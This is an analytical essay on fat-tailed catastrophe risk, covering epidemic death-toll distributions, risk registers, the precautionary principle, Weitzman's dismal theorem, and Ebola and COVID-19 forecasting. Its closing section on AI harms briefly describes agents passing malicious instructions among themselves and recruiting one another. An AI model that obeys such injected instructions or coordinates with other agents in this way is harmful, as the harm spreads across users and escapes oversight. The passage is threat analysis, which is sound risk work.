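$$L + \int_L^H \left(\frac{x}{L}\right)^{-\alpha} dx = L\left[1 + \frac{(H/L)^{1-\alpha}-1}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

With H/L equal to 80,000 and α equal to 0.6, the expected toll is 22.7 million deaths per epidemic. At one epidemic every ten years, that is about 2.3 million expected deaths a year.

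The expected shortfall is the average toll in the 1 percent of years when epidemics exceed the 100-year toll of 4.6 million deaths. These epidemics contribute 2.2 million of the 2.3 million deaths expected per year, so the average toll in those years is 100 times that contribution, about 222 million.

The table repeats the calculation for two other tail exponents. (When α is 1, the expression in square brackets becomes 1 + ln(H/L).)

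| Measure | Chronic cause | Epidemics, α = 1.0 | Epidemics, α = 0.6 | Epidemics, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 20 million | 0.12 million | 2.3 million | 14.6 million |
| 100-year toll | 20.6 million | 1 million | 4.6 million | 32 million |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | 20.7 million | 10 million | 222 million | 1.4 billion |
| Yearly chance of more than 200 million deaths | practically zero | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 210 |

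With an α of 0.6, the chronic cause has almost nine times as many expected deaths as epidemics. It also has the larger 100-year toll, even though people usually think of that as a measure of extremes. Epidemics have more than ten times the expected shortfall and a higher chance of killing over 200 million people.

The 100-year toll and the expected shortfall rank the hazards differently, although both describe the worst 1 percent of years. The 100-year toll is only the lowest toll in those years, so it would be the same whether the worst epidemics killed 10 million people or 8 billion. The two exceedance curves cross at about 20.7 million deaths, a toll that each hazard has a 1 in 245 chance of exceeding in a given year. The 100-year level is just short of this crossing, so the chronic cause ranks first there. At the 1,000-year level, epidemics rank first, with a toll of 215 million compared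 with 20.8 million for the chronic cause.

How much α matters also depends on the measure. Epidemics rank first on expected deaths only if α is below about 0.37, on the 100-year toll if it is below about 0.43, and on expected shortfall if it is below about 0.89. We can't estimate α that precisely from the historical record. But whatever α is, epidemics are more likely than the chronic cause to kill 200 million people in a year, because the chronic cause practically never does.

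The upper limit on an epidemic's death toll affects only some of the measures. If no epidemic could kill more than 800 million people, expected deaths would drop from 2.3 million to 0.9 million a year and the expected shortfall from 222 million to 84 million. The 100-year toll and the chance of more than 200 million deaths would not change, so someone who distrusts every estimate of the limit can still use those two measures.

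### Chronic disease and pandemics in real figures

The invented chronic cause is about as deadly as cardiovascular disease, which WHO estimates killed about 19.8 million people in 2022, mostly through heart attacks and strokes. A comparable figure for pandemics has to come from a model, because the death count in most years is close to zero.

*Pandemic risk*, by Fan, Jamison and Summers, estimates that influenza pandemics kill 720,000 people a year on average. Severe pandemics like that of 1918 account for about 95 percent of these deaths. The exceedance curve behind the estimate has a tail exponent of about 1.33, so the average is finite even without a cap on the death toll. This result is partly built in, because the curve's formula only allows exponents above 1.

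Madhav, Jamison and colleagues later used simulation instead of fitting a curve to past tolls. Their model draws a virus's properties at random, starts an outbreak and simulates its global spread until transmission stops, accounting for travel, immunity and countermeasures. They simulated the next year 100,000 times. In these simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, of which influenza accounted for 1.6 million and new coronaviruses for 0.9 million. P4H, a health-financing network, compares the total with yearly deaths from lower respiratory infections before COVID-19.

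The simulated average is close to the one in the invented example, but the two hazards have very different tails.

| Measure | Invented epidemics, α = 0.6 | Respiratory pandemics in Madhav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 2.3 million | 2.5 million |
| 100-year toll | 4.6 million | 68 million |
| 1,000-year toll | 215 million | 220 million |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | 222 million | about 144 million |
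| Share of expected deaths from tolls above 200 million | 87% | 18% |

Most of the harm in the simulation comes from pandemics that kill tens of millions of people, which happen several times a century. The simulated 1,000-year toll is only three times the 100-year toll, whereas under the invented power law it is 46 times as large. Over that range, the simulated tail falls about as fast as a power law with an exponent of 2. This fits Corral's expectation that outbreaks reach limits long before they kill most of the population, although the limits in the simulation come from the modellers' assumptions about how people and viruses behave.

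Those assumptions are also the main reason to doubt the estimates. Madhav and colleagues give the 100-year toll a 95 percent interval of 58 to 80 million, but they obtained it by resampling their simulated years, so it doesn't cover the possibility that the model is wrong. They warn that an enormous pandemic could provoke a much stronger response than they assumed or cause society to collapse. They also leave out laboratory accidents, deliberate releases and viruses that nobody yet suspects of infecting humans, and therefore call their figures a lower bound. *Global health 2050*, a report on reducing premature death, relies on the same estimates, which Madhav and colleagues prepared for the commission that wrote it, so it doesn't provide independent support.

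If the simulation is roughly right, cardiovascular disease causes about eight times as many expected deaths as respiratory pandemics. Pandemics rank higher on the other three measures, including the 100-year toll, on which the invented epidemics came second. The gap in expected deaths would narrow if we counted years of life lost instead of deaths, since about 44 percent of the simulated pandemic deaths are among people under 40, and few people that young die of heart disease.

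These figures don't support Taleb's claim that people worry too much about diabetes and too little about Ebola. By WHO's count, diabetes directly caused about 1.6 million deaths in 2021. The simulated average for viral haemorrhagic fevers, the group that includes Ebola, is 26,000 a year, about one-sixtieth as many. Even the 1,000-year toll from these fevers in sub-Saharan Africa, where 72 percent of their expected deaths occur, is 2.5 million. Diabetes kills that many people worldwide in under two years. Taleb would have a better case with influenza, which has about as many expected deaths as diabetes and a far greater chance of an extreme toll.

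### Bayes' rule and the newspaper question

Taleb's question about 2 billion sudden deaths has an exact answer once we put numbers on the possible causes. Chronic disease is not a serious candidate, so take epidemics from the worked comparison and nuclear war as the rival. Let T be the event that more than 2 billion people die suddenly, E an epidemic that kills more than 100,000, and W a nuclear war. If we ignore the tiny chance that both happen in the same year, Bayes' rule gives

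$$P(E \mid T) = \frac{P(E)\,P(T \mid E)}{P(E)\,P(T \mid E) + P(W)\,P(T \mid W)}$$

An epidemic starts with probability 0.1 a year and kills more than 2 billion with probability 20,000^(−0.6), or 0.0026. Suppose that a nuclear war has a 1 in 500 chance of starting in a given year, and that one in 50 such wars would kill more than 2 billion. Then

$$P(E \mid T) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.0026}{0.1 \times 0.0026 + 0.002 \times 0.02} \approx 0.87$$

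so a reader of the newspaper should be about 87 percent sure that the cause was an epidemic. The chance of reading such a newspaper is the denominator, about 1 in 3,300 a year.

If both causes were a thousand times rarer, that chance would fall to 1 in 3.3 million a year, but the answer would still be 87 percent, because the factor of a thousand cancels out of Bayes' rule.

The same rule applies to a single death. If we pick one at random from a long stretch of the imaginary history and know only that either the chronic cause or an epidemic was responsible, the chance that it was the epidemic is 2.3 divided by 22.3, or about 10 percent. This chance depends on the ratio of expected deaths, whereas the probable cause of 2 billion sudden deaths depends on the ratio of exceedance probabilities. Taleb and the newspapers he criticises can therefore both be right about the cause they had in mind.

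### Frequency-toll curves in industrial safety

Regulators of chemical plants and other dangerous sites have long compared whole *F–N curves*, which plot the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N, with both axes on logarithmic scales. An F–N curve is an exceedance curve that shows frequencies instead of probabilities, and the two are almost equal for rare accidents.

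Regulators then compare the curve with a limit. The Dutch guideline allowed accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and accidents with at least 100 deaths once in 10 million years, so accidents with ten times the toll had to be a hundred times rarer. If the limit fell only tenfold for each tenfold increase in deaths, small and large accidents could contribute equally to expected deaths. The steeper Dutch limit is stricter about large accidents, which reflects a judgement about how much worse it is when many people die together.

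A fat-tailed hazard can stay within such a limit at small tolls but exceed it at large ones. For example, a plant might have accidents with at least 10 deaths once in 10 million years, a hundredth of the frequency the guideline allows. If the tolls have a tail exponent of 0.6, the plant's curve crosses the limit at about 270 deaths, and accidents with at least 1,000 deaths happen about six times as often as the guideline permits.

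Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used a single point on the curve as a benchmark. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A single point is easier to apply but can miss a crossing like the one in the example. Both approaches judge each site separately, so a country with a thousand plants just inside the limit could have a thousand times the risk that the limit seems to allow.

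### One scenario per hazard in the UK register

The British government ranks national emergencies using a single point for each hazard. The latest edition of its register, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and is the public version of an internal security assessment. It contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

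For each risk, officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate the chance that it happens at least once in the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks, and score that likelihood from 1 to 5. The five bands are below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. Officials also score the scenario's harm on seven dimensions, such as human welfare, the economy and essential services, and combine these into one impact score from 1 to 5. The likelihood and impact scores place the risk in a five-by-five matrix.

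The method has sensible features. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), written for an earlier edition, explains that both scales are logarithmic, so large differences fit on one chart, and that lines around each point show the uncertainty in the scores. Outside experts challenge the assessments. The register is mainly meant to help prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and full hospitals, and a concrete scenario is more useful for that than a curve. But officials and journalists also read the matrix as a ranking. For example, BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that the update identifies a pandemic and the failure of the water supply as the most severe risks the country faces. Both are in the same box, with catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent.

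An invented example shows what information can be lost when two hazards are placed in the same box. A country of 70 million people has a 30 percent chance of a major flood in the next five years, and the flood's death toll follows an exponential distribution with an average of 5,000. The country also has a 15 percent chance of an epidemic that kills more than 1,000 people, and the distribution of the epidemic's death toll has a tail exponent of 0.6.

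| Deaths | Five-year chance of a deadlier flood | Five-year chance of a deadlier epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 15% |
| 5,000 | 11% | 5.7% |
| 20,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1.6 billion | 0.9% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 0.24% |

If officials choose a scenario with 5,000 deaths for both hazards, both fall in the 5 to 25 percent likelihood band with the same impact, and the flood looks slightly worse because it is about twice as likely. The curves cross at about 10,500 deaths, above which the epidemic is more likely, but the matrix doesn't show this. Over five years, the flood has 1,500 expected deaths and the epidemic has about 32,000. Even if no epidemic could kill more than 1 percent of the population, the epidemic would still have 4,900 expected deaths.

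Officials could instead choose the toll that each hazard has a 1 percent chance of exceeding, which is 17,000 for the flood and 91,000 for the epidemic. But both hazards would again score 5 for fatalities, because the highest impact score has no upper limit and covered any toll above 1,000 deaths in the 2023 edition.

If officials disregard tolls with less than a 1 percent chance over five years, they leave out about 15 percent of the flood's expected deaths and about 96 percent of the epidemic's. The same cutoff would remove most of the expected deaths from any hazard whose harm comes mainly from very unlikely tolls.

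The real pandemic entry is hard to check for a related reason. It assumes that up to half the population falls ill. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office assumed that 2.5 percent of people who fell ill would die. If that still holds, the scenario means about 860,000 British deaths, or 1.25 percent of the population. In the simulations by Madhav and colleagues, a pandemic that kills that share of the world's population has about a 3 percent chance of starting within five years, below the register's 5 to 25 percent. A pandemic with as many deaths as the official count for COVID-19 has a 10 to 14 percent chance, which is within the register's range. The register may therefore combine the likelihood of a moderate pandemic with the impact of a severe one. Countermeasures could also explain part of the gap, because the simulations include them and the register's scenario does not.

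Another official ranking, the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), puts a pandemic in a different band. It also uses one reasonable worst case per hazard and scores from 1 to 5. GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reports that the assessment puts the chance of a pandemic above 25 percent. Without the curves behind the two scores, readers can't tell whether officials disagree about the danger or have described pandemics of different sizes.

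Averaging the scores of grouped risks can also hide the most severe ones. In the 2023 edition, officials combined some sensitive risks into categories and plotted each category's average score. A category with one risk that scores 5 for impact and four that score 2 would appear at 2.6, although the risk that scores 5 might account for nearly all the possible harm.

The register doesn't rank emergencies against steady causes of death, because officials assess what they call chronic risks, such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, by a separate method. Antimicrobial resistance kills an estimated 7,600 people a year in the UK, according to the Cabinet Office's 2023 methodology, but the matrix leaves it out. This separation is close to what Taleb recommends, and it makes sense for emergency planning, since a problem that builds up over decades doesn't call for an emergency response.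 But it also means that a minister can't use the matrix to divide money between hospital infections and pandemics.

The register's rules already let officials give a risk more than one scenario if the impacts would differ substantially, as they do for coastal, river and surface-water flooding. Adding a second scenario each for a pandemic and the water supply, both with a chance of about 1 percent over five years, would partly remedy the problem by showing how much worse each risk could get.

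## Deciding how much concern and money an extreme hazard deserves

Diabetes directly kills about 60 times as many people a year as Ebola and the other viral haemorrhagic fevers kill on average in simulations. Someone who thinks people worry too much about diabetes and too little about Ebola therefore needs a reason other than expected deaths. Taleb and his co-authors have offered two such reasons: some losses are so final that no gain can make up for them, and an epidemic is cheap to stop while it is small. Someone who holds this view could also argue that Ebola gets so little money that the next dollar would do an unusual amount of good.

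### Ruin and the precautionary principle

Taleb, Read and colleagues make the argument from finality in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They propose that nobody should take an action that might severely harm the whole public unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and that those who want to take it must prove this. They confine the rule to harm that is *systemic*, meaning that it spreads instead of staying local, and that could end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. For bounded, local harm they accept cost-benefit analysis. The principle doesn't cover vaccination or small amounts of nuclear power, whose accidents stay local. In their view, it does cover genetically modified crops, because the plants can cross with wild ones and farmers grow a single crop over huge areas.

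Part of their argument is that small chances of ruin build up over repeated attempts, just as small yearly chances do. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per attempt becomes a 63 percent chance of ruin after 10,000 attempts and 99 percent after 46,000. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable. But ruin becomes inevitable only if the risk per attempt stays roughly constant. If it fell by 1 percent with each attempt, the chance of ever being ruined would be only about 1 percent.

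They also argue that we should measure harm over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so the harm is infinite, and even a tiny probability of infinite harm outweighs any finite benefit. But this reasoning applies to every option. Suppose that banning a modified crop has a one in a billion chance of leading to extinction, through famine and then war. Then the ban and the crop both have infinite expected harm, and we can choose between them only by comparing the probabilities, which treating the harm as infinite was supposed to make unnecessary.

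The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything, because inaction has risks too. Taleb and colleagues answer a simpler version of this objection, that anyone who took the principle seriously could never cross a road. They reply that pedestrians look before they cross and that one person's fatal mistake doesn't spread to anyone else. This is a good answer for local risks. For wider risks, they argue that ordinary natural risks are practically zero because nature has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. But that record comes mostly from a world without air travel, and they also warn that global connections make extinction more likely.

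The principle has little bearing on Ebola because it restricts actions that people propose, and an outbreak isn't one. It does support barriers against spread, such as the travel limits that Taleb wanted, but the paper also warns that extra interventions against a threat of ruin may create new systemic risks. The principle would also apply only if Ebola threatened ruin. In October 2014 the paper listed Ebola among recent headlines, and compared following such headlines while ignoring even larger risks to worrying about the wine on the Titanic.

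By the time of COVID-19, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo were calling pandemics in general a source of existential risk, partly because the fitted tail exponent is below 1 (*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, 2020). But a tail exponent can't show that any known disease can kill everyone.

### The dismal theorem

Economists have a separate argument about unbounded loss, which starts from how much people value money when they are poor. In Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the question is how much consumption people today would give up to provide one extra unit, for certain, in about two centuries. Set today's consumption at 1 and call future consumption, after all climate damage, C. An extra unit is then worth C^(−η) to the people who get it, where η (eta) measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, a common estimate, people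 who have a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as we do. The average value is

$$V = \beta\,E\left[C^{-\eta}\right] = \beta\,E\left[e^{-\eta Y}\right], \qquad Y = \ln C$$

where β is a discount for time and E stands for the average over everything that could happen.

If Y follows a bell curve and we know its standard deviation, V is finite. But we have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data. When Weitzman allows for the chance that it is larger than the estimate, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which has a similar middle but power-law tails. As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power of |Y|, so V is infinite. Subexponential insurance claims violate the Cramér condition for the same reason. More data makes the tail thinner, but V remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

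Weitzman doesn't take the infinity literally. He sets a floor, D, under consumption to represent the collapse of civilisation, and ties it to λ (lambda), which measures how much people would pay to avoid a small chance of reaching the floor. When η is 2, D is 1/(1 + λ). The *dismal theorem* is that V grows without limit as λ does, however much data we have.

This is still a problem when λ is finite. Estimates of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a λ of about 100, which values a life at 100 years of consumption. At the floor, an extra unit of consumption is then worth about 10,000 times what it is worth today, so a one in a million chance of ending up there adds 0.01 to the average value of an extra unit. If λ is 1,000, the same chance adds 1, as much as a certain future with today's level of consumption. Nobody knows what λ should be for a whole civilisation, and the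 answer to the policy question may depend mostly on it.

### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built some of the models that Weitzman was criticising, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it applies to the climate. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), he describes Weitzman's theorem as holding under limited conditions. According to the draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), the value of an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption has to fall more slowly than that value rises.

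He argues that the second condition probably fails. He uses ice-core data covering 400,000 years to estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had assumed a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, including the effect of gases that warming itself would release, and called his own figures "unbelievably crude". But Weitzman had anticipated this reply. Even if temperature has a limit, nobody knows how much damage 12°C would do, so the limit on temperature doesn't usefully limit the harm.

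Nordhaus also examines past declines in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Declines of more than 15 percent follow a power law with an exponent of about 4.2. If the chance of falling below a fraction c of earlier output shrinks in proportion to c^a, the average of c^(−η) is infinite only if η is at least a. (The draft gives a + 1, apparently because it uses a as the exponent of the density.) With η at 2 and a at 4.2, η is far below that threshold, so the average is finite. For declines of more than 70 percent, though, he estimates an exponent of 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75, which puts η less than half a standard error below the threshold. The most extreme of those observations all come from Liberia, so they can't establish whether the average is finite.

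Nordhaus's strongest point is that Weitzman's theorem does not include policies. It gives the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption, but a government has to choose between actions based on the difference each one makes. If the worst asteroids cannot be deflected, they can account for most of the expected loss without affecting how much to spend on deflection. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. That would put him fairly close to Nordhaus, who agrees that analysts have to look carefully at extreme outcomes.

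Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo cite Weitzman's dismal theorem as proof that weighing costs against benefits is a mistake when a risk is existential. But Weitzman himself set a lower limit on consumption so that he could still weigh them, and concluded that the analysis would look more like buying insurance against a catastrophe.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Treating a loss as unlimited would justify enormous spending on negligible risks. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that might destroy humanity and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10²⁰, or 1 in 10 to the power of a million. Since nobody can prove that a probability is exactly zero, anyone who could describe a sufficiently terrible outcome could then direct the world's spending.

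Nordhaus responds by treating the catastrophe as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. Under Weitzman's own formula, removing a small chance q of collapse is worth about λq years of consumption. Suppose the world consumes $100 trillion a year and λ is 1,000. Removing a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance is then worth $10 million, and the $10 trillion deflection is worthwhile only if the chance of impact is above about 1 in 9,000. The weakness is that the result depends heavily on the choice of λ. Someone who counts all future generations might choose a λ of a million, and would then pay for the deflection at a chance of about 1 in 9 million.

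If the possible loss has a limit, a fat tail doesn't automatically give a hazard priority. A 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst possible loss, say 1,000 years of consumption, amounts to an expected loss of 0.1 years. A 1 in 100 chance of losing 20 years amounts to an expected loss of 0.2 years, so it deserves more concern and money, even if that hazard can't cause a larger loss.

Another answer is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in a million. Most people do this in daily life, but the result depends on how we divide up the risks. A thousand projects that each have a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a disaster would all fall below the threshold, although together they have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing one.

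The source of a probability also matters. An astronomer's estimate of a 1 in a million chance of an asteroid impact is based on counts of asteroids and their orbits. If the same estimate is based only on a story that nobody can rule out, there is usually an equally good story in which the proposed action causes the disaster, and the two roughly cancel. Taleb and colleagues give a narrower reply to people who ask whether we should also take precautions against the Loch Ness monster. They say that no decision depends on whether it exists, and that it could only harm people at Loch Ness. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that probability and consequence should be multiplied, which is hard to reconcile with their refusal to do so for ruin.

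For practical decisions, Nordhaus suggests repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events to see whether the decision stops changing. Suppose planners consider only the 100-year earthquake and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. If the distance barely changes when they include the 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes, they can stop there. If it keeps growing as they add rarer earthquakes, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the decision depends on the rarest earthquakes, and the planners should say so.

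Ordinary pandemics don't raise this problem, because nobody regards a 4 percent yearly chance of 10 million deaths as tiny. Advocates can argue for spending on them using expected deaths, without assuming infinite losses.

### The price of waiting

The argument for acting early depends only on the growth rate. If cases double every 20 days, a 60-day delay allows three doublings, or eight times as many cases. The table starts from 100 cases and assumes about 100 contacts to trace for each patient, as in Dallas in 2014.

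| Delay | Cases | Contacts to trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10,000 |
| 20 days | 200 | 20,000 |
| 60 days | 800 | 80,000 |
| 120 days | 6,400 | 640,000 |

The delay also raises the final toll. If a response reduces R to 0.5, each existing case leads to one more on average before the outbreak ends, so an outbreak of 100 cases stops at about 200 and an outbreak of 800 at about 1,600. This assumes the response works equally well at both sizes, which is optimistic when there are 80,000 people to trace.

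Most outbreaks stay small, so responding early to all of them means paying for some that would have ended without much help. Suppose that a response costs $20 million now or $160 million in 60 days, and that only one outbreak in 25 keeps growing. Responding early to all 25 costs $500 million, while waiting to see which one grows costs $160 million. Early action saves money only if more than one outbreak in eight would keep growing.

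Counting the deaths changes the answer. If the outbreak that grows kills 11,300 people when the response is late and an eighth as many when it is early, the extra $340 million prevents about 9,900 deaths. That is $34,000 per death prevented, which many governments would consider a bargain. If only one outbreak in 250 keeps growing, each death prevented costs about $490,000, and in a poor country the money would almost certainly save more lives if spent on something else.

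False alarms can also do harm. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine caused a paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in about one in 100,000 of them. In 2014 Taleb and colleagues compared overreacting to a risk that isn't systemic with having dangerous surgery for a benign growth.

The case for acting early therefore depends on the action. In November 2014, Bar-Yam criticised American health authorities for calling it unscientific to quarantine health workers who returned from West Africa. A three-week quarantine is a small burden compared with an outbreak in an American city, unless it discourages nurses from volunteering in Sierra Leone, where cases were still rising. Many early measures impose little burden, but one that slows the response at the source can cause more deaths than it prevents.

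### The West African epidemic as a test

Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and WHO declared an international emergency in August. About two dozen earlier outbreaks since 1976 had each killed fewer than 300 people. In September the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that, without more intervention or a change in behaviour, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting. In another scenario from the same analysis, isolating about 70 percent of patients by late December nearly ended the epidemic by 20 January.

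In response, the United States sent about 3,000 troops to build treatment centres and train staff, the United Nations set up an emergency mission, and local teams traced contacts and organised safe burials. The epidemic ended in 2016 with about 28,600 recorded cases and 11,300 deaths. Nearly all of them were in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and two people died in the United States.

So the writers who told Americans not to worry about catching Ebola were right about the risk to their readers, but it is harder to say whether they were right about the danger of the epidemic. The projection of 1.4 million cases assumed that nobody would do more, and people did much more. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue that nobody can judge a forecast by its accuracy if it led people to act, and they cite Anthony Fauci's warning in June 2020 that American COVID-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day.

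That defence is fair but dangerous, because it can excuse any failed prediction of disaster. We can still check whether cases were growing as fast as the forecaster claimed before the response began, and whether growth slowed first in the places that acted first. In Liberia new cases were already falling by the time most of the American treatment centres opened, and the 11 centres that the military built there treated only 28 Ebola patients, so they can't have stopped the epidemic. They are also an example of how a late response can spend money on centres that few patients use. Safer burials, isolation in existing clinics and people's own caution are more likely explanations for the decline, and some of that caution came from the alarm.

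An epidemic's final death toll is weak evidence of who judged the risk better. Suppose a sceptic in September 2014 gave Ebola a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, and an alarmed observer gave it 1 in 20. The sceptic was 99.9 percent confident that no such disaster would happen, and the observer was 95 percent confident. When it didn't happen, the odds shifted towards the sceptic by a factor of only 1.05. It would take dozens of similar epidemics to tell whose estimate was better, even though the estimates differed fiftyfold.

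### The exchange over COVID-19 forecasts

The same disagreement returned in 2020. In March, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making decisions about COVID-19 without reliable data. In June, he published a critique with Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner, *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. The paper by Taleb and colleagues is partly a reply to that critique.

They agree that the forecasts were poor, but they think the critics were also wrong to expect a single number to be accurate, because with a tail exponent of 1 or less there is no average for the forecast to approach. They quote the statistician Andrew Gelman, who accepted that such point forecasts are close to useless and added that forecasting a whole distribution is really hard. They want decisions to be based on the tail of the distribution instead.

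They also reject the case for waiting, because more observations from ordinary outbreaks add little knowledge about extremes, and evidence from an extreme outcome arrives too late to prevent it. Uncertainty should make people more cautious, just as a passenter who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane. The analogy works if getting off does little harm. They accept that lockdowns can do lasting damage and describe them as a consequence of failing to monitor borders and limit superspreading events sooner. Ioannidis's demand for better data is therefore a much stronger objection to a long lockdown than to masks or a quarantine for travellers.

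Ioannidis and his co-authors called Cirillo and Taleb's choice of 72 large epidemics selection bias, arguing that tens of millions of outbreaks with only a couple of deaths must have occurred. Taleb and colleagues replied that the study was explicitly about epidemics with more than 1,000 deaths, and that learning about extremes requires studying them.

The odds for small outbreaks and the tail fitted to large epidemics are each right for different decisions. If 20 million small outbreaks produced 72 large ones, a new cluster of cases has about a 1 in 280,000 chance of becoming a large epidemic, and the fitted tail is irrelevant until it does. COVID-19 had killed 1,000 people by mid-February 2020, and Ebola had by mid-August 2014. From then on, the large epidemics were the right comparison, and a government that kept using the odds for small clusters would have badly underestimated the danger.

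Ioannidis and colleagues had also calculated that in most of the hardest-hit places, the daily risk of dying of COVID-19 for someone under 65 was about the same as the risk of dying while driving 13 to 101 miles. Taleb and colleagues answer that if 1,000 more people than usual have died, the cause is almost certainly the virus and not car accidents. That is a way to identify the cause of a disaster, but a 40-year-old would learn more about her own risk from the comparison with driving.

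### Comparing what the next dollar prevents

The best way to judge whether people worry "too much" about a hazard is to ask what more worry would achieve. For a budget, this means comparing how much harm the next unit of spending would prevent in each place it could go. A hazard's total harm matters only as an upper limit on what spending could prevent.

Diabetes causes 1.6 million deaths a year, and viral haemorrhagic fevers have an expected toll of 26,000. Suppose another $100 million a year for diabetes would prevent 1,000 deaths, or about 0.06 percent of the total. The table gives invented figures for the effect of spending the same amount on the fevers, where the first money pays for basic surveillance and vaccines and later money has less effect.

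| Spending on haemorrhagic fevers | Cut in original expected deaths | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | 10% | 2,600 |
| Second $100 million | 3% | 780 |
| Third $100 million | 1% | 260 |

The first $100 million should go to the fevers and the second $100 million to diabetes, although diabetes kills 60 times as many people. If somebody has already paid for the basic surveillance and vaccines, the first $100 million should go to diabetes instead. The premise that Ebola is neglected can therefore support Taleb's conclusion, but it is a claim about current budgets, and he would have to back it with figures. Chronic diseases can be neglected too, and many people with diabetes in poor countries get no treatment.

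This method also shows how much the uncertainty about the tail matters. The first $100 million is better spent on the fevers than on diabetes as long as the fevers' true expected deaths are above 10,000 a year, so the estimate of 26,000 could be more than double the true number without changing the decision. Someone who thinks that deaths in a catastrophe are worse than the same number spread over many years can also give them more weight. The second $100 million would go to the fevers if each of those deaths counted at least 1.3 times as much as a death from diabetes, and the third if each counted almost four times as much.

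Pandemic influenza is a stronger candidate for funding than Ebola. Its expected deaths are about the same as those from diabetes. A $100 million programme that reduced expected influenza deaths by 0.1 percent would prevent 1,600 deaths a year, which would make it a better use of the money than spending on diabetes in this example.

The value of an extra dollar can also change within weeks. While cases were doubling every 20 days, each day of delay in reversing the West African epidemic would have added about 3.5 percent to its final toll, or roughly 400 deaths. If preventing a death from diabetes costs $100,000, as in the example, reversing the epidemic one day earlier was worth about $40 million. In September 2014 there were probably many ways to do that for less, and Taleb was right to want money and staff in Liberia quickly. By the spring of 2015, another treatment centre there would have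 prevented almost no deaths, and spending the money on insulin would have done more good.

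## Whether harms from AI add up or multiply

AI has no record of mass death, so nobody can fit a tail to its past death tolls as Cirillo and Taleb did for epidemics. To decide whether its harms would add up like deaths from ladder falls or multiply like deaths in an epidemic, we have to consider how AI could kill people and whether one failure would make the next more likely.

The argument about tails entered AI safety partly through Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Its chapter on safety engineering introduces tail events and black swans (Taleb's name for rare, consequential events that people didn't foresee) as important concepts for managing risks from AI. An appendix, *Long-Tailed and Thin-Tailed Distributions*, explains the difference between the two kinds of distribution in more detail. A reader can't tell from this alone which kind describes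 harms from AI, because those harms arise in several ways.

### Sorting the harms

The table sorts four kinds of harm by process. (An *agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages or running programs, with little supervision.)

| Harm | Effect of one failure on the next | What limits the toll |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer injures the person who asked | None | One user |
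| A widely used model has a dangerous fault | None, but every copy has the same fault | The number of people who use it before the developer withdraws it |
| Agents pass a malicious instruction to each other | Each agent that obeys exposes others | The number of connected agents that would obey |
| Agents recruit or imitate one another | Each recruit makes further recruits more likely | The number of agents that can communicate |

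Suppose people ask a model 10 million medical questions a day, and one answer in 10 million leads to a death. If the mistakes are unrelated, they cause about 365 deaths a year, and the chance of 1,000 or more is below 1 in 10¹⁶¹. But copies of a model share flaws in a way that separate doctors don't. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that the developer releases an update that makes one answer in 10,000 fatal, and takes three days to withdraw it. That would kill 3,000 people. The possibility of such an update adds only three expected deaths a year to the 365, but it accounts for practically all the risk of a year with more than 1,000 deaths. If the developer took a month to withdraw the update, it would kill 30,000 people.

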